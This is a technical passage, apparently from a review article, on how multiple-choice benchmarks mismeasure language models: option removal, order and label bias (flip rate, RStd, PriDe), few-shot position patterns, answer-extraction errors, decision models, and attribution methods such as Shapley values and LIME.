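Here p is how often the model picks the intended answer, and p₀ is 1/5 for the first test and 1/4 for the second. A score of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the "none of the above" test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31, GPT-5.1 scored 0.20 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which means GPT-5.2 picked the intended answer only about 30% of the time. The order was nearly reversed on the second test, where Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.47, GPT-5.1 scored 0.42 and Gemini scored 0.26.

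These look like alarming failures for strong models, but I would not put much weight on them as evidence of ignoring the question.

The samples are small. Gemini's uncorrected rate on the first test was 77% with a standard error of 12 points, which implies only about a dozen items.

The larger problem is that the tests have no independent answer key. Suppose GPT-5.2 rewrites a question badly, so that one of the old options is still correct, and then picks that option. The test would count this correct answer as a failure. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether a sample of outputs followed instructions, but not whether the intended answers were correct. A low score could therefore come from poor rewriting, poor solving or a reluctance to choose "none of the above". Having people check the rewritten questions, and then giving the same set to every model, would remove poor rewriting as a possible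 cause.

### Taking the options away

A tester can also remove the options and have the model write its own answer. Marking this answer is difficult because "steel", "the metal one" and "the stainless steel spoon" may all deserve credit. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model checks whether the written answer means the same thing as the gold answer.

They tested this on hard mathematics problems, where a program can reliably check the written answers. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the program and 1 is perfect agreement, answer matching scored 0.97, even with a small matching model. A much larger model that judged answers without seeing the gold answer scored 0.72, and multiple choice scored 0.26. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the tested model had picked the right option but written a wrong answer.

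On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across models and changed how some of them ranked. These results cover only part of the benchmark, because many questions make no sense without their options. In the spoon item, for example, "the silver one" would be a good answer if the materials weren't listed. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics.

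A similar gap appears in chatbots with web search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six of them one day's news questions with and without five answer options. Across 850 paired answers, accuracy was 86.9% with the options and 70.2% to 71.1% without them, depending on which of three models graded the answers. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. The chatbots' ranking stayed the same, though fewer pairs could switch places among six chatbots than among the 17 models that Chandak and colleagues ranked.

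Some of this gap is just guessing. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, subtract that part. Their measure of exploitation, E, compares accuracy with k options (M) to free-text accuracy (F) plus the expected gain from blind guessing:

E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k]

For the news chatbots, F is about 0.71 and k is 5, so blind guessing would raise accuracy to about 0.77. Actual accuracy was 0.87. Blind guessing therefore accounts for about 6 points of the 16-point gap, and the other 10 points need another explanation.

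Raman and colleagues compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that could reason after seeing the options scored significantly higher on multiple choice than on free text. When models reasoned only before seeing the options, multiple-choice scores still predicted free-text performance well.

Options can also lower accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that, on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what characters in a story believe, removing the options substantially improved the accuracy of reasoning models but lowered that of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 0.557 to 0.510. The average gap could therefore be near zero even when the options helped on many items and hurt on many others, so testers should report both counts.

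### What lies behind the gap

The 10 points left over in the news study could have several causes. A chatbot may have ruled out some options and guessed among the rest. It may have recognised an answer it could not produce unaided, or used the options as search terms. The options may also have shown what kind of answer the question required, such as an exact date rather than a month.

To discourage guessing, Balepur and colleagues (2025) suggest borrowing negative marking from human exams and letting models abstain. If a wrong answer on a four-option item loses a third of a point, a blind guess has an expected score of 1/4 − (3/4 × 1/3) = 0. A model that can rule out two wrong options still gains on average by guessing, so this rule alone doesn't deal with elimination.

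To make elimination less useful, Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each item with "No other option is correct". This option replaced the gold answer in one item out of k and a random distractor in the others. If it replaces glass in the spoon item, ruling out wood and plastic leaves both steel and the new option, and the model still has to decide whether steel is right. The change reduced the advantage that reasoning models got from the options. But a model that avoids such options would also lose marks, so the drop doesn't measure elimination alone. Raman and colleagues also found that making the distractors harder did not reliably reduce exploitation, and increased it for some models.

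Recognizing a correct answer is easier than producing one, even without eliminating other options. A tester can check for recognition with single-option prompts like those in the 2024 suite. Chandak and colleagues did this on the mathematics problems, requiring the model to accept the gold answer and reject every distractor. Estimated accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But agreement with the program on individual problems was only 0.43, so the two methods often gave credit for different problems.

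If the options only clarify the question, adding the missing detail to the free-text version ("give the exact date") should close the gap between the two formats. If the model works backwards from the options, making it commit to an answer before it sees them should help prevent this. The second check works less well for reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once the options appear.

A model that works backwards from the options still uses the question. Given 3x + 7 = 22 and the options 3, 4, 5 and 6, it can try each number until 5 fits, which requires the equation but not the ability to solve it. Chandak and colleagues noticed something similar in their models' longer answers to multiple-choice items. The models usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their result was not among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The options showed that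 their first answer was wrong, which an open question from a user would not have done.

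## Changing the order, the labels and the way answers are read

On the spoon item, a model that picks steel because steel conducts heat well should pick it under any letter. If moving the options or renaming the labels changes the answer, something other than the content has affected it. Testers can check this on any benchmark without writing new items.

### How a permutation test works

Four options have 24 possible orders. To save calls, testers often use only the four cyclic rotations, in which each option moves down one place and the last one moves to the top:

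| Order | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | wood | glass | steel | plastic |
| Rotation 1 | plastic | wood | glass | steel |
| Rotation 2 | steel | plastic | wood | glass |
| Rotation 3 | glass | steel | plastic | wood |

Across the four versions, every option appears once under every letter. The tester sends each version separately and notes which option the letter in the reply stood for. A model that picks steel every time answers C, D, A and B, while a model that answers C every time has picked steel, glass, wood and plastic in turn.

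The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content is not the same in every order:

flip rate = (questions whose chosen content changes) / (all questions)

Calculating the flip rate doesn't require an answer key. A question counts as flipped if the model's answer changes in even one order, so testing more orders can raise the rate but never lower it. The rate from four rotations is therefore a lower bound on the rate from all 24 orders.

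Recall standard deviation (RStd) does need the key. The tester takes the versions in which the gold answer is at A and works out the success rate, r₁, then does the same for B, C and D. With r̄ as the mean of the four rates,

RStd = √( [(r₁ − r̄)² + (r₂ − r̄)² + (r₃ − r̄)² + (r₄ − r̄)²] / 4 )

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose two models each answer the same four questions in all four rotations:

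| Gold answer at | Questions model X misses | Model X's recall | Questions model Y misses | Model Y's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | question 1 | 75% | none | 100% |
| B | question 2 | 75% | none | 100% |
| C | question 3 | 75% | none | 100% |
| D | question 4 | 75% | all four | 0% |

Models X and Y both get 12 of 16 answers right and change their answer on every question, so each has an accuracy of 75% and a flip rate of 100%. Model X has an RStd of 0 because its wrong answers are spread evenly over the positions, while model Y has an RStd of 43 points. With rotations, a model that never flips always has an RStd of 0, because it gets each question right at every position or wrong at every position.

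That guarantee no longer holds if the tester uses only the benchmark's original order, as early work with RStd did. The questions with their answer at D then differ from those with their answer at A, and they may be harder. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini score each MMLU option separately from 0 to 100, with no letters and no list. Position could not affect the scores, but RStd was still 3.2 points. Some MMLU options, such as "all of the above", make no sense alone, and when one of these is correct it is nearly always at D (37 of 41 cases in their sample). Without those questions, accuracy at D rose from 77.4% to 82.6%.

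### Early findings and the letter A

Two papers from 2023 prompted most of this research. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that reordering the options changed models' performance substantially. Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved every correct answer to the same position and found large changes in accuracy. They also introduced the bias measure RStd. According to Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, the two papers explained the effect differently. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected that models are uncertain between their leading options and that a preference for certain positions then determines the choice. Zheng and colleagues mainly attributed the effect to a preference for certain labels, regardless of the options'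 content.

In an ordinary list, A is always at the top, so a preference for the label looks the same as a preference for the position. Moore, Roberts and colleagues separated the two in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), using a prompt that had no question and the word "choice" in place of every option. They put the labels in all 24 orders and averaged each label's probability across those orders. All five models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, preferred A wherever it stood in the list.

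They also made four versions of MMLU, each of which never puts the correct answer at one of the four labels. A model that always answers A would score about 33% on three of them and zero on the version where A is never correct. GPT-2 came close to this, with 32% to 34% on three and 0.7% on the fourth. Its score on ordinary MMLU was 23.1%, which looks like random guessing, though slightly below the expected 25%. Mistral scored 39.3% on ordinary MMLU, 27.3% when A was never correct and 51.2% when D was never correct. Llama 3 varied less, scoring 57.4%, 56.0% and 62.9% on the same three tests. These are small models by today's standards, and they answered without any solved examples in the prompt.

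### Dividing out the label's share

If a model favours some labels regardless of content, a tester might measure the preference and remove it. Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, assumes that the probability a model gives a label is proportional to two things multiplied together:

p(label) ∝ prior(label) × content(option under that label)

The prior is the probability the model gives a label regardless of the option attached to it, and the content term is the probability it gives the option regardless of its label. Suppose the prior is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for each of the others, and the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on a question. Without correction, the answer is A. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, or 0.25, 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125 after rescaling to sum to one. The corrected answer is B, because A's probability only equals its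 prior, while B's is higher than its prior.

The prior itself comes from rotations. Take the probability of label A in each of the four rotations of the spoon item and multiply the four numbers. Wood, glass, steel and plastic have each been under A once, so the product is

prior(A)⁴ × content(wood) × content(glass) × content(steel) × content(plastic)

times a constant that is the same for every label. The product for B has exactly the same content terms, with prior(B)⁴ in front. Taking the fourth root of each product and rescaling therefore leaves only the priors. PriDe does this for a small sample of questions, averages the results and applies the average to the rest in their original order. With a 5% sample, the cost is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95, or 1.15 calls per question, compared with four for a full set of rotations.

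The method assumes that one average prior fits every question. It also needs label probabilities, which several leading models no longer return. For those models, the tester can ask every question with its answer options in all four rotations and take a majority vote on the content of the chosen options. When Hanna and Feng did this on MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.9%, and GPT-4.1 mini's barely changed.

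### Accuracy, flips and lean

Hanna and Feng wanted to know whether methods that make a model less sensitive to order also make it more accurate. They tested four models on 1,140 MMLU questions (20 from each subject) and all 1,172 ARC-Challenge test questions, using the four rotations and decoding settings meant to minimise randomness. When the models had to reply with a letter only, the results were as follows:

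| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.02 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.42 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.29 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.56 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.26 |

On MMLU, Claude changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions when the order of the options changed, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 mini, but its RStd was much lower. A tester who looked only at RStd would conclude that order barely affects Claude.

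Asking Llama to reason briefly before answering reduced its RStd on MMLU from 5.56 to 0.81 and raised its accuracy by 6.5 points, but its flip rate only went from 54.7% to 53.3%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Llama thus became about equally accurate wherever the gold answer stood, yet its answers changed about as often as before. One possible explanation is that the model no longer favours a particular letter but writes a different argument each time the prompt changes, and some of those arguments are wrong. The majority-voting results fit this explanation, since voting helped Llama more after reasoning (from 65.6% to 70.7%) than before. Reasoning improved all three measures for GPT-4.1 mini, while Qwen's flip rate and RStd both rose slightly.

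Hanna and Feng also had the models write an answer before seeing the options and then match it to one of them. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate to 12.6% and its RStd to 0.45, with no clear change in accuracy. The written answer stayed the same in all four rotations and the models repeated only the matching step, so a flip here means that a model matched the same answer to different options when their order changed. Llama did this on about half of the questions. Many of its written answers were probably wrong and matched none of the options well, which would make the matching step close to a guess.

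When a fixed text-similarity program did the matching, the flip rate was zero by design because the program ignores order, but GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell to 46.7%. A low flip rate alone is therefore not a good reason to choose a method.

### One score, two causes

Ok and colleagues give a mathematical reason why single scores for order bias are hard to interpret. They start from another common score, which ignores the answer key and measures how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. In a full set of rotations, a question whose answer never changes contributes one answer to each letter. If steel wins every time, the letters are C, D, A and B. Such a question cannot make the totals uneven, so any unevenness must come from the questions that flip. With K letters, and f standing for each letter's share of all answers,

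standard deviation of f = flip rate × skew

where the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among the flipping questions alone. The equation is exact. A model that flips on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 gets a score of 0.03, and so does one that flips on 10% with a skew of 0.3. RStd splits in a similar way, into the flip rate and a second factor for how much the flipping questions' accuracy depends on the gold answer's letter.

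Ok and colleagues applied this to 41 open-weight models and versions of models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate was closely tied to accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.95, while the skew was only loosely tied to it (−0.33). Part of the first link is arithmetic. Every flipping question has at least one wrong answer among its K versions, so

flip rate ≤ K × (1 − accuracy)

A model with an average accuracy of 95% on four-option questions cannot flip on more than 20% of them. Below 75% accuracy there is no such limit, but the rank correlation among those results was still −0.88.

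PriDe lowered the skew but barely changed the flip rate. An example from Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, suggests why. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, it answered A in all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when "heat" was at A. With "electrical" at A and "heat" at B, it gave A 56% of the probability and B 44%. Dividing by a prior, the model's average preference for each letter, corrects this answer only if the prior for A is more than 1.27 times the prior for B (0.56 / 0.44).

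The other remedy asks each question twice, with the options in a given order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each option. An option at A in one version is at D in the other, so its result reflects the model's preference for both letters, and an option at B is affected by the preferences for B and C. A preference that declines steadily from A to D therefore cancels out. A preference for A and D over B and C remains, because it favors the same two options in both versions. On average, this method removed about a third of the flips.

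PriDe and the reversal method both lowered RStd from 6.4 to 3.6 points, but only the reversal method made the models' accuracy ranking more stable. After it, 10.6% of model pairs changed order across rotations, compared with 15.4% both before correction and after PriDe. The reversal method also raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but the share of questions given the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points. About two in five of the questions whose answers stopped changing across rotations ended up with a wrong answer every time.

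### Current models and repeated prompts

Ok and colleagues also tested three recent closed models on 535 MMLU questions from five subjects. A closed model may answer differently when given the same prompt again, so they sent the original order twice. The table compares how often two calls disagree when the order is the same and when it differs.

| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Two calls, same order | Two calls, different orders | Skew |
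|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.026 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% | 0.011 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, changing the order made no detectable difference beyond what repetition produced. Only GPT-6 Luna showed a clear extra effect, of about four points. Much of Luna's 34% flip rate may be ordinary randomness, which would be easy to miss without the repeated calls. The flip rate and skew should be reported separately because multiplying them can hide large differences between models. The products for Luna and Terra are similar, at 0.0038 and 0.0030, although Luna flips about three times as often.

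These results are a reason for caution about Hanna and Feng's flip rates for GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were also measured through commercial interfaces. Hanna and Feng repeated prompts for only 100 questions per benchmark and acknowledge that some flips may come from randomness on the provider's side. Sol's low figure is encouraging, but Sol is only one model, was tested on a few hundred questions, and always reasons before it replies.

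### Patterns in the examples and the layout

Solved examples in the prompt can also give away answers through the position of the correct option. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built NonsenseQA, a test on which knowledge cannot help. It has 1,000 "questions" of 5 to 20 random words, each with four options of random words, one of them marked correct at random. They gave it to 13 open-weight models with five solved examples in the prompt.

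The models scored around 25%, as expected, with the answers in their original order and the gold answers spread over the letters. When the researchers moved the gold answer to the same position in every test question and example, several models scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%. GPT-OSS-20B wrote in its reasoning that the earlier answers had all been the same letter, while Qwen3-8B used the pattern without mentioning it.

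If five examples in a row have the answer C and the sixth question is gibberish, C is the sensible guess, so choosing it is hardly a defect in a model. But it matters when testers move gold answers around to measure position bias. If they also move the answers in the examples, a model can score well by copying the pattern, and the test no longer isolates a preference for a position.

Nowak and colleagues propose replacing the letters with identical dashes and having the model write out its chosen option in full. A small program then picks the option closest in meaning. With this method, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25% on the nonsense questions, but Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS-20B stayed well above that. On five real benchmarks, the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell by two-thirds on average. Some of that reduction comes from removing a pattern that the researchers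 had put into the examples. On GPQA, where they did not alter the examples, the variance roughly halved, and on the ten-option MMLU-Pro it did not fall on average.

The labels and punctuation used to lay out the options can affect how models rank. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested 48 layouts on questions about images. The layouts combined four kinds of label (A, a, 1 and I), four ways of setting off the label (such as "A." or "(A)") and three ways of separating the options. They rotated the options in every layout to control for order. On one benchmark, LLaVA-OV went from second-lowest of seven models to the top when the layout changed, with a difference of almost 50 points in accuracy. Newer models varied less. On another benchmark, GPT-5.2 mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8%, and GPT-5.2 nano from 57.2%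 to 61.4%.

Rosenthal and colleagues trace part of the effect to how models split text into tokens. Some split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", so the plain token "A", which the model has to produce as its answer, never appears in the prompt. These models often lost accuracy in the affected layouts. Gemma 3, which always keeps the letter separate, varied least in the main comparison. A four-point gap between two models on a leaderboard may therefore be weak evidence that one is better unless both were tested with the same layout. Even using the same layout may not be enough, since it can suit one model and not the other.

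### When the probabilities and the text disagree

A tester can change the score without changing the prompt by reading the answer differently. *"My Answer is C"* (Wang et al., 2024) describes a mismatch between the probabilities for the first token of a reply and the answer in its text. A model trained for conversation may begin its reply with "The" or "Deserts", and the most probable of the letters A to D at that point may differ from the letter it writes later.

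*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) measured how well different ways of reading a model's answer agree with human readers. Eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters answered questions from a corrected subset of MMLU under four kinds of prompt. Four people read 1,000 of the replies and recorded the answer each model seemed to settle on, or marked the reply as having no valid answer. The table gives each method's agreement with these readers, corrected for chance (Cohen's kappa).

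| Prompt | Label probabilities | Pattern search for a letter | xFinder-Llama | Between human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reply | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Reasoning first | n/a | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Fixed answer format | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Solved examples | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Label probabilities match the written answer well when the prompt requires a fixed format, but much less well when the format is open. They cannot be used when the model reasons first, because the answer then depends on reasoning that has not been written when the probabilities are measured. A pattern search, which looks for phrases such as "The answer is", does worst when models reason. It found no answer in 8.2% of those replies, and in 11.3% of those to science and mathematics questions.

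xFinder-Llama, the third method, is a language model trained to extract answers. It comes closest to the human readers but has failings of its own. In one reply, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then concluded "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers counted such contradictions as invalid. Molfese and colleagues made 1,000 replies of this kind, and xFinder-Llama recognised 1.9% of them as invalid. On other deliberately ambiguous replies it often supplied a letter anyway, and that letter was usually the correct one, up to 90% of the time on some benchmarks. The extractor was apparently solving the question itself, and the tested model would have got the credit.

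Reading errors also distort permutation tests. If a program misreads 2% of replies at random, a stable model will appear to flip on about 8% of questions, because each question has four replies that could be misread (1 − 0.98⁴). Unreadable replies can also make a method look better than it is. In Hanna and Feng's results, reasoning seemed to raise Claude Haiku 4.5's MMLU accuracy from 84.5% to 86.8%. But 35 of its 1,140 replies without reasoning had no usable letter and were counted as wrong. Among the usable replies, its accuracy was 87.2% both with and without reasoning. Most of the apparent gain may come from better compliance with the format, although the unusable replies might have fallen on harder questions.

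### Decision models

Decision models, a newer kind of system, take a text, a question and a list of options and return one probability per option in a single pass. Developers use them to route customer requests, choose tools or classify messages. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Fastino Labs, lists Jev, Decider and Mammoth as other examples. These models give black-box testers the probabilities that many chat interfaces have stopped returning. They don't write a reply, so testers have no text to interpret and no written answer that could contradict the probabilities.

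The probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. On the hidden questions of one public leaderboard, the error was 2.0% for GLiDE V1.2 and 8.0% for Jev 1.14. Calibration can be much worse elsewhere. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested an open decision model called Laya on 12-option questions and found that its confidence averaged 95% while its accuracy was 74%.

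The order of the options still affects some of these models' answers. Over 24 random orders of 12 options, the released version of Laya changed its answer on 31% of questions. A version that Khan and colleagues trained further, with the options shuffled, changed its answer on 11%. That version was also trained on new questions, some from the same family as part of the test material, so shuffling may not account for all of the improvement. A third version never changed its answer, because it processes the options in parallel and their order cannot affect the result.

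Laya's probabilities also depend on which other options are in the list. Khan and colleagues kept the gold answer and one rival fixed and added more options around them. Each doubling of the list multiplied the odds of the gold answer against that rival by between 1.3 and 7.9, depending on the version of the model and the set of questions. In the spoon item, adding a ceramic and a bamboo spoon would change how strongly the model prefers steel to wood. This could not happen in a model that scored each option separately. Balepur and colleagues inferred similar group dynamics from gaps in accuracy in 2024, but here the effect can be seen directly in the outputs, at least for one small model on synthetic texts.

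### What a flip shows

Suppose a model picks steel in the original order and glass in the first rotation. If it picks steel every time the tester repeats the original prompt, and glass every time the tester repeats the rotated one, the order must have changed the answer. Without the repeated calls, the change could be due to chance if the model's replies vary.

The order may have mattered for several reasons. The model may favour a letter or a place in the list, it may have copied a pattern from the examples, or it may have selected steel but given the wrong letter, a step that studies of internal activations can examine more closely. It may also have had no clear preference among the options. Ok and colleagues found that flips are concentrated on questions where the model's two most probable options have similar probabilities. In a typical case, a randomly chosen question that flips has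 a smaller gap between these probabilities than a randomly chosen stable question about 85% of the time. The pattern was weaker but still present among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so it is not explained solely by models flipping less on questions that are easy for them.

A near-tie and a slight preference for a letter can together flip an answer when neither would alone. With steel at 0.51 and glass at 0.49, almost any lean towards a letter decides the answer, whereas only a very strong lean could do so with steel at 0.95. A high flip rate may therefore mean that a model knows little about the subject, even if its preference for any letter is weak. Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the flips, since they observed the two together but did not vary one to test its effect on the other.

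## Tracing an answer to words in the prompt

A choices-only prompt removes the whole question. Testers can also remove or replace smaller pieces of the prompt, down to single words, and score each piece by how much it influenced the chosen option. Researchers call this attribution. The methods below need only repeated queries, and they measure the effect of the words directly instead of relying on the model's explanation of which words mattered.

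The simplest method is to remove one word, ask the question again and record how much the answer changes. This can miss redundant words. The spoon item contains "hot" twice, in "hot soup" and in "gets hot first". If the model needs only one of them, removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so both look irrelevant. An Alignment Forum post, *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, describes this problem in larger models, whose output sometimes depends on a kind of vote among several places in the text. Changing one of three such places barely affects the output. The post addresses this with the Shapley value, which gives each of the three a third of the credit.

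### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper in game theory, divides a result among the players who produced it together. Here the players are parts of the prompt. The tester adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when part i joins:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts other than i. The number of parts is n, and v(S) is the output, such as the probability of answering C, when only the parts in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i.

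With two parts, the question Q and the options O, there are only two orders, and each counts for half:

φ(Q) = ½ [v(Q) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(O)]

φ(O) = ½ [v(O) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(Q)]

Suppose the probability of C on the spoon item is 0.25 with neither part, 0.25 with the question and four blank options, 0.45 with the options alone and 0.85 with both. The question's score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.20, and the options' score is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.60 = 0.40. The two scores add up to 0.60, the full rise from 0.25 to 0.85, because Shapley values always add up to the total change.

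If a model needs both parts, the whole rise of 0.60 comes when the second part is added, whichever part that is, so each part gets half of it. The table compares this model with two other invented ones.

| Model | Neither | Question only | Options only | Both | Shapley value of each part | Drop when one part is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both parts | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
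| Adds up separate hints | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Needs either part | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 |

The three models have identical Shapley values, so a tester who saw only these scores could not tell them apart, although removing the question would affect each model very differently. The third would have to remember the correct letter, since it picks C even when the options are blank.

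### LIME, and the price of an explanation

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour. In the version for language models in Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes, the tester masks words at random, runs the model on each altered prompt and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs:

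predicted output = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the fitted weight wᵢ is the word's score. Altered prompts closer to the original count for more in the fit, because the formula only has to be accurate near the original. A linear formula cannot represent parts that matter only together. For the first model in the table, the best fit with all four prompts counting equally gives each part a weight of 0.30. The formula then predicts 0.70 for the full prompt and 0.10 for the empty one, but the true probabilities are 0.85 and 0.25.

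Both methods need many queries because they test each word in many combinations with the others. Two words make four combinations, ten make 1,024 and fifty make over a thousand trillion. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) notes that exact Shapley values become infeasible to compute as the input grows, so in practice testers sample the combinations. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that a typical LIME explanation takes about 1,000 altered prompts. Explaining 50 examples would take 50,000 queries, which they price at over $100 for GPT-4o.

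These figures assume that the interface returns probabilities. *TokenSHAP* (2024) does not need them, because it compares the text of the replies with and without each word. That suits long replies better than single letters, since the textual similarity between "B" and "C" means little. Random variation in the replies is also a problem because, as *llmSHAP* (2025) points out, the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values may fail when a model samples its answers. A tester could estimate each probability by sending each prompt 100 times, but 1,000 altered prompts would then require 100,000 calls for one exam question.

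### Swapping words instead of deleting them

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, build the random variation into their method, distribution-based sensitivity analysis. GPT-4 suggests close synonyms for each word in a prompt. The tested model then answers the original prompt 40 times and each altered prompt 40 times, and a program converts every reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The word's score is the energy distance between the two sets of replies:

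energy distance = 2 × (average distance between the sets) − (average distance within the first) − (average distance within the second)

To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the program shuffles the replies between the two sets hundreds of times and counts how often the shuffled distance is at least as large as the real one.

Rauba and colleagues demonstrated the method on legal and medical texts, not on multiple-choice questions. In the medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. The models also ranked the words very differently. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest for any pair among seven models was 0.44. Rauba and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words. Some of the disagreement may be noise, though, because words with no detectable effect would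 be ranked more or less at random. Running the method twice on the same model would help show how much of the disagreement is noise.

Forty replies would measure a model's answer to a multiple-choice item only coarsely. If a model picks steel about half the time, a synonym would have to change that share by about 22 percentage points to be distinguishable from sampling error. Synonyms keep the prompt readable, but they test something narrower than deletion does. Replacing "hot" with "warm" tests whether the exact word matters, and the model's answers might not change even if they depend on the soup's temperature.

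### Explaining an expensive model with a cheap one

Liu and colleagues cut the cost of explaining a large model's answers by running LIME, or a sampling version of the Shapley method, on a small model instead. They screen the small model in two steps. First, they test statistically, on up to 50 examples, whether its explanations are at least 90% as good as the large model's own. Then, for each new question, they use the small model's explanation only if both models give the same answer. Otherwise, they run the explanation method on the large model.

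Liu and colleagues judge an explanation by its fidelity, which is how often its simple formula correctly predicts the large model's answers to altered prompts. They report over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost when small models are used to make the explanations. The 90% is relative to the fidelity of explanations made with the large model itself. On 1,321 MMLU questions from five subjects, LIME explanations made with GPT-4o correctly predicted its answers to 88.0% of altered prompts, compared with 80.8% and 82.2% for explanations made with two small Qwen models. The 9.5% is an average for GPT-4o over three tasks, and it assumes that the small models run locally for free. On the same assumption, the cost for MMLU alone was about 18%, because of the screening and the questions on which the models disagreed.

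The second screening step matters a lot on hard material. For high-school chemistry, explanations from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted GPT-4o's answers only 58.6% of the time across all questions, but 73.4% of the time where the two models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations reached 80.4%. These percentages are hard to judge without a baseline, because if most deletions leave the answer unchanged, a rule that always predicts the original answer would also score well.

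In a more practical check, Liu and colleagues used the scores to delete the least important solved examples from GPT-4o's prompts, stopping before its performance fell below 90% of the original level. On MMLU chemistry, they could delete 41% of the examples using a proxy's scores, 49% using GPT-4o's own and 29% at random. The proxy's scores therefore carried useful information about GPT-4o, but if GPT-4o uses a cue that the proxy does not, the proxy's explanation will leave it out.

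### What a heatmap measures

Attribution scores are often shown as a heatmap, with the most influential words in the darkest colour. The master's thesis *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) presents such heatmaps for GPT-4 on selected MMLU questions. Its method, gSMILE, is derived from LIME. It removes or alters words in the prompt and measures how much the reply changes, using the distance in meaning between the words of the new reply and those of the original. It then fits a weighted linear formula and colours each word in the prompt by its weight.

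The thesis says the MMLU heatmaps show that gSMILE can "reveal the model's internal reasoning", but the method only records changes in the output text. If the reply includes an explanation, a word can get a high score for changing the explanation's wording even when the chosen letter stays the same. On the spoon item, dark shading on "hot" would be some evidence against the odd-one-out strategy, which ignores the soup, but it wouldn't show whether the model compares conductivity or merely associates "hot" with "steel".

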